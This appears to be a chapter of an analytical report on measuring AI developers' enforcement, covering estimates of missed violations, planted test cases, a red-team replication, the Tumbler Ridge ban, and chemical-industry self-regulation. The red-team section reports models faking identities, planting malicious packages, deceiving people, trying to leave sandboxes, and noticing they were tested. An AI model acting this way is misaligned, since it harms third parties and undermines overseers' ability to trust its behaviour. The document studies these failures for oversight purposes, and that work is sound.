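For events that happen at unpredictable times, outsiders can count months instead of trials. xAI acknowledged unauthorized changes to Grok's prompt in February and May 2025, about three months apart. If such changes occurred at random, once every three months on average, and xAI had fixed nothing, there would still be a 14% chance of six months without another change and a 5% chance of nine.

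### Estimating what two searches both missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in another catch. Two searches for violations allow a similar estimate:

estimated total = (found by search A × found by search B) / found by both

Suppose two teams separately read the same 10,000 transcripts. Team A finds 12 violations, Team B finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. Team B found 8 of Team A's 12, so it seems to catch about two-thirds of violations. If so, the 10 it found are two-thirds of the total, which would be about 15. The teams found 14 different violations between them, so they probably missed one.

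Anthropic's July search found three break-ins. Its much wider search of 481 million transcripts found four, including the same three. The formula gives:

(3 × 4) / 3 = 4

The estimate can't be trusted, because the searches violate both assumptions behind it. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic has found every break-in.

The formula works only if both searches covered the same material. The January break-in was in a set of transcripts that the July search never scanned, so its absence from the July results is not evidence of how many incidents the July search missed in the transcripts it did scan.

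The formula also assumes that an incident missed by one search is no more likely than the rest to be missed by the other. But Anthropic ran both searches, relied on AI in both, and knew about all four break-ins before it started the wider one. If Claude tends to rate a certain kind of misconduct as acceptable, both searches could miss it.

An invented example shows how badly this can distort the result. A developer has 20 violations, and each search has a 90% chance of catching each of the ten obvious ones and a 10% chance of catching each of the ten that look innocent. Each search will find about ten violations, with about eight in common, so the formula will give a total of about 12. Together the searches will have found nearly 12 different violations, so the company will conclude that almost nothing is missing, even though about eight violations are still hidden.

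When searches tend to miss the same things, the estimate is too low, so outsiders should treat it as a minimum. The estimate from Anthropic's numbers could hardly have been reassuring anyway, because whenever the later search finds everything the earlier one found, the formula returns the later search's total and implies that nothing is left to find.

METR could run a better version under its agreement with Anthropic. It could use another developer's model to search a random set of transcripts before seeing Anthropic's results for the same set. The four break-ins are too well known for this, but less serious violations would work.

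### Correcting a falling count

A company can estimate the share of violations it detects by planting realistic test violations without telling the people or systems that review them. It can then correct its figures by dividing the number of recorded violations by that share. The figures below are for a hypothetical developer that planted 100 test cases each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
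| Recorded violations | 120 | 60 |
| Planted cases caught | 60 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Estimated actual violations | 200 | 240 |
| Range, given uncertainty about detection | 175 to 240 | 175 to 340 |

The company could announce that violations had fallen by half, even though the best estimate is that they rose by 20%. The ranges overlap, so an outsider can't be sure that violations rose, but can safely reject the claim that they halved.

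The number of violations also depends on how much work the agents did. If the developer's agents did twice as many tasks in the second year, the estimated number of violations per task fell by 40%, even though the total grew. The total is a better measure of the harm done, while the rate better shows whether the models or staff now break the rules less often. If a company publishes only one of these figures, it has probably chosen the one that makes it look better.

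Planted cases can mislead if they are easier to spot than real ones. Staff tend to invent obvious violations, whereas Mythos 5 produced a long and fairly persuasive argument that it was doing nothing wrong. It would help to have outsiders write some of the cases, or to base them on violations the monitors are known to have missed.

### Anthropic's replication of its worst incident

Anthropic considers Mythos 5's publication of a malicious software package the most worrying of the four break-ins. To test whether newer models would do something similar, it built a simulated hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. An AI auditor simulated the environment and tried to elicit bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system.

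Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports these rates "out of 150 runs". In a separate test, it gave models coding tasks they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

| Model, roughly oldest first | Severe action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
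| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The drop from 82% to about a third is far too large to be chance if each model had 150 runs. But it overstates the newer models' improvement, because Mythos 5 was unusually bad. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better in the hacking exercise than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company. The sandbox test is more encouraging, because rates there have mostly fallen from one generation to the next.

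Anthropic says the hacking exercise probably produced higher rates of misconduct than a fixed test would, because the auditor was trying to provoke it. Nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions. Anthropic is also reluctant to use the results to rank its models precisely.

The most serious reason to doubt these results is that in every run with a severe action, the model had written, correctly, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The newer models may have behaved badly only because they recognized the test, in which case the 31% and 33% figures overstate the danger. But the exercise cannot rule out that they are as ready as Mythos 5 was to decide that a real system is fake when that suits the task.

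It is also hard to know whether Anthropic's repairs caused the improvement. The company found no single root cause. Its best evidence comes from training exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with some of these exercises and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable, but now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

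Researchers have since taken a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and finished its training with a wider range of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, it averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both models started from the same copy, so this comparison is stronger evidence of the exercises' effect than one between different models would be. But the test covered only 12 simulated scenarios, and an AI model did the grading.

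Outsiders can repeat some of this work. Anthropic has published Petri, a simpler version of its internal auditing tool, and anyone could use it on models they have access to. They could not fully reproduce Anthropic's results, because the internal tool can do more.

### The Tumbler Ridge ban

The Tumbler Ridge case is the clearest example of a company imposing a sanction that did not work. In February 2026, according to DW, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school in the Canadian town, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

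Nobody seriously disputes the ban, but she got around it with a second account, which OpenAI eventually found and shared with the police. It would help to know how long she used that account and whether her conversations on it also set off alerts.

OpenAI staff considered telling the police in 2025, but the company decided against it (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). This may be true, but it is very hard to test because it depends on what the police would have found and done eight months before the shooting.

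OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referring conversations to the police and no longer requires that a user discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence, according to The Next Web (2026). Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The table lists the main changes and how an outsider could test them.

| Change | Evidence that OpenAI made it | Evidence that it works |
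|---|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for telling the police | The written criteria and the number of referrals | Outside experts review a random sample of banned users whom OpenAI did not refer |
| A direct contact with Canadian police | A named contact on each side | The time between OpenAI's decision and the police receiving the file |
| Better detection of banned users who return | A record of changes to the system | The share of test users who get back in after a ban |
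| Regular reviews of the automated thresholds | Dated reviews | The share of planted violent conversations that the system flags |

The easiest part of enforcement to test is whether a developer detects banned users who return. OpenAI could ban 100 test users and have them try to return with new email addresses, phone numbers and devices. If it caught all 100, it could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than about 3% of such attempts get through. If it caught only 60, a ban would do little more than inconvenience a determined user.

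Outsiders need to check whether OpenAI refers too many people to the police as well as too few. A lower threshold will send the police more people who were never going to hurt anyone, some of them in distress or writing fiction. OpenAI should publish how many people it refers and how often the police thought the referral was justified. In O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government, the company committed to work on transparency about its reports to the police, but it did not commit to publishing particular figures.

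In that letter, dated February 26, 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its referral criteria with experts "several months ago". This suggests that at least some of the changes came before the shooting. OpenAI says it would now refer the shooter's first account to the police. If the criteria it would use were already in force by early February, reviewing users previously banned for violent conversations might have led the company to call the police in time. Outsiders should ask when each change took effect and whether OpenAI reviewed old cases under it. They should ask the same of any company that relaxes a threshold it now considers too strict.

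More evidence may soon become public. On December 5, The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. These should help outsiders judge whether the case met OpenAI's old threshold, but they will not show what the human reviewers recommended.

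Internal documents could show whether the enforcement worked. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Sam Altman has said he is "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police. OpenAI may have sound legal objections to the order, but an outsider can't check whether it has fixed what caused that decision without knowing how the company reached it.

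### What counts of banned accounts can show

Some developers publish figures on enforcement against customers. A Future of Life Institute survey, with entries up to October 2025, lists what each company releases. Anthropic gives the number of accounts it bans for breaking its usage policy, the number of appeals, its reports of child sexual abuse material and the requests it receives from law enforcement. OpenAI describes operations it has disrupted, such as influence campaigns, and gives the number of accounts it banned in them. The survey found no public reports of this kind from xAI.

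These figures show that a company bans people, but they give very little evidence of whether the bans work. OpenAI's June 2025 ban would have counted as one success in a yearly total, even though OpenAI missed the person's second account. If it had caught that account too, the same person would have counted as two successes.

A rise in bans could mean that more people are breaking the rules, the company has more users, its detection has improved, or one spammer opened 50,000 accounts with a script. A fall is just as ambiguous. Ban counts are more useful if the company separates spam from serious misuse, estimates how many people are behind the accounts, and reports how long each violation lasted before the ban.

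Appeals can also mislead, because many people who lose a free account don't bother to appeal, and the company may reject good appeals. Suppose a company bans 200,000 accounts, receives 10,000 appeals and reverses 500 bans. The company might suggest that only 0.25% of its bans were wrong, when the true share could be higher. It could get a fairer estimate by having somebody outside the enforcement team review 1,000 bans chosen at random.

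Social media companies have a better measure. Facebook takes a random sample of what its users see and has people check it, whether or not its filters flagged it. In late 2020, it estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views of content included hate speech. This figure does not automatically fall when the filters get worse. Facebook's parent company later hired the accounting firm EY to check its enforcement figures, and EY concluded in 2022 that they were fairly stated.

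Chatbot conversations are more private than posts, and many people would object to a stranger reading a random sample of them. A developer could have a model classify the sample and release only the totals, though the model would misclassify some conversations. Measuring the rarest and most dangerous violations would also require an enormous sample. If nobody plans violence in 10,000 sampled conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 300 per million.

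### Chemical makers and the need for a comparison group

Even an accurately measured fall in violations does not prove that enforcement caused it, because violations may have fallen everywhere. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of how much a comparison group can change the conclusion.

The programme began in Canada in 1985, shortly after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The main US trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, transport and plant safety, and reported their own progress. At first the association did not require outside checks, and it rarely if ever expelled a company for falling short.

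Emissions from members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, were falling. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members were improving faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which US plants have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987. Their data covered about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly.

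Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, weighted air pollution by toxicity, and compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members. On average, membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% relative to the comparison plants. If pollution at a typical non-member's plant fell from 100 units to 60, pollution at a similar member's plant would have fallen only to about 70, and its owner could still have advertised a 30% cut.

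The programme may have worked better against accidents. In a companion study, the same two researchers found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If the same is true of AI developers, they will fix violations that expose their own secrets faster than violations that mostly hurt other people.

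In the mid-2000s, the association began requiring independent certification. There is little evidence on whether this helped, and it is not very encouraging. Hui Li, Neha Khanna and Martina Vidovic studied accidents at US chemical plants and found no clear sign that certification had reduced them. Certifiers mainly check whether a company has a proper system for managing its risks. They are also hired by the company they certify, much as the auditors in Gujarat were hired by the factories they inspected, most of which they passed.

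AI developers can already get a similar certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A customer can take this as evidence that the company has procedures and somebody responsible for them. But the customer cannot learn from it how often Claude breaks its rules, or whether it does so less often than other models.

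Researchers could compare chemical companies because every large plant had to report the same emissions in the same form, whether or not it had joined the programme. AI developers publish no comparable figures on violations by their models. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could fill part of the gap by running the same test on every developer's models before and after one developer announces a repair. If only that developer's violation rate fell, the repair would be a much more likely explanation than if the other developers' rates had fallen too.
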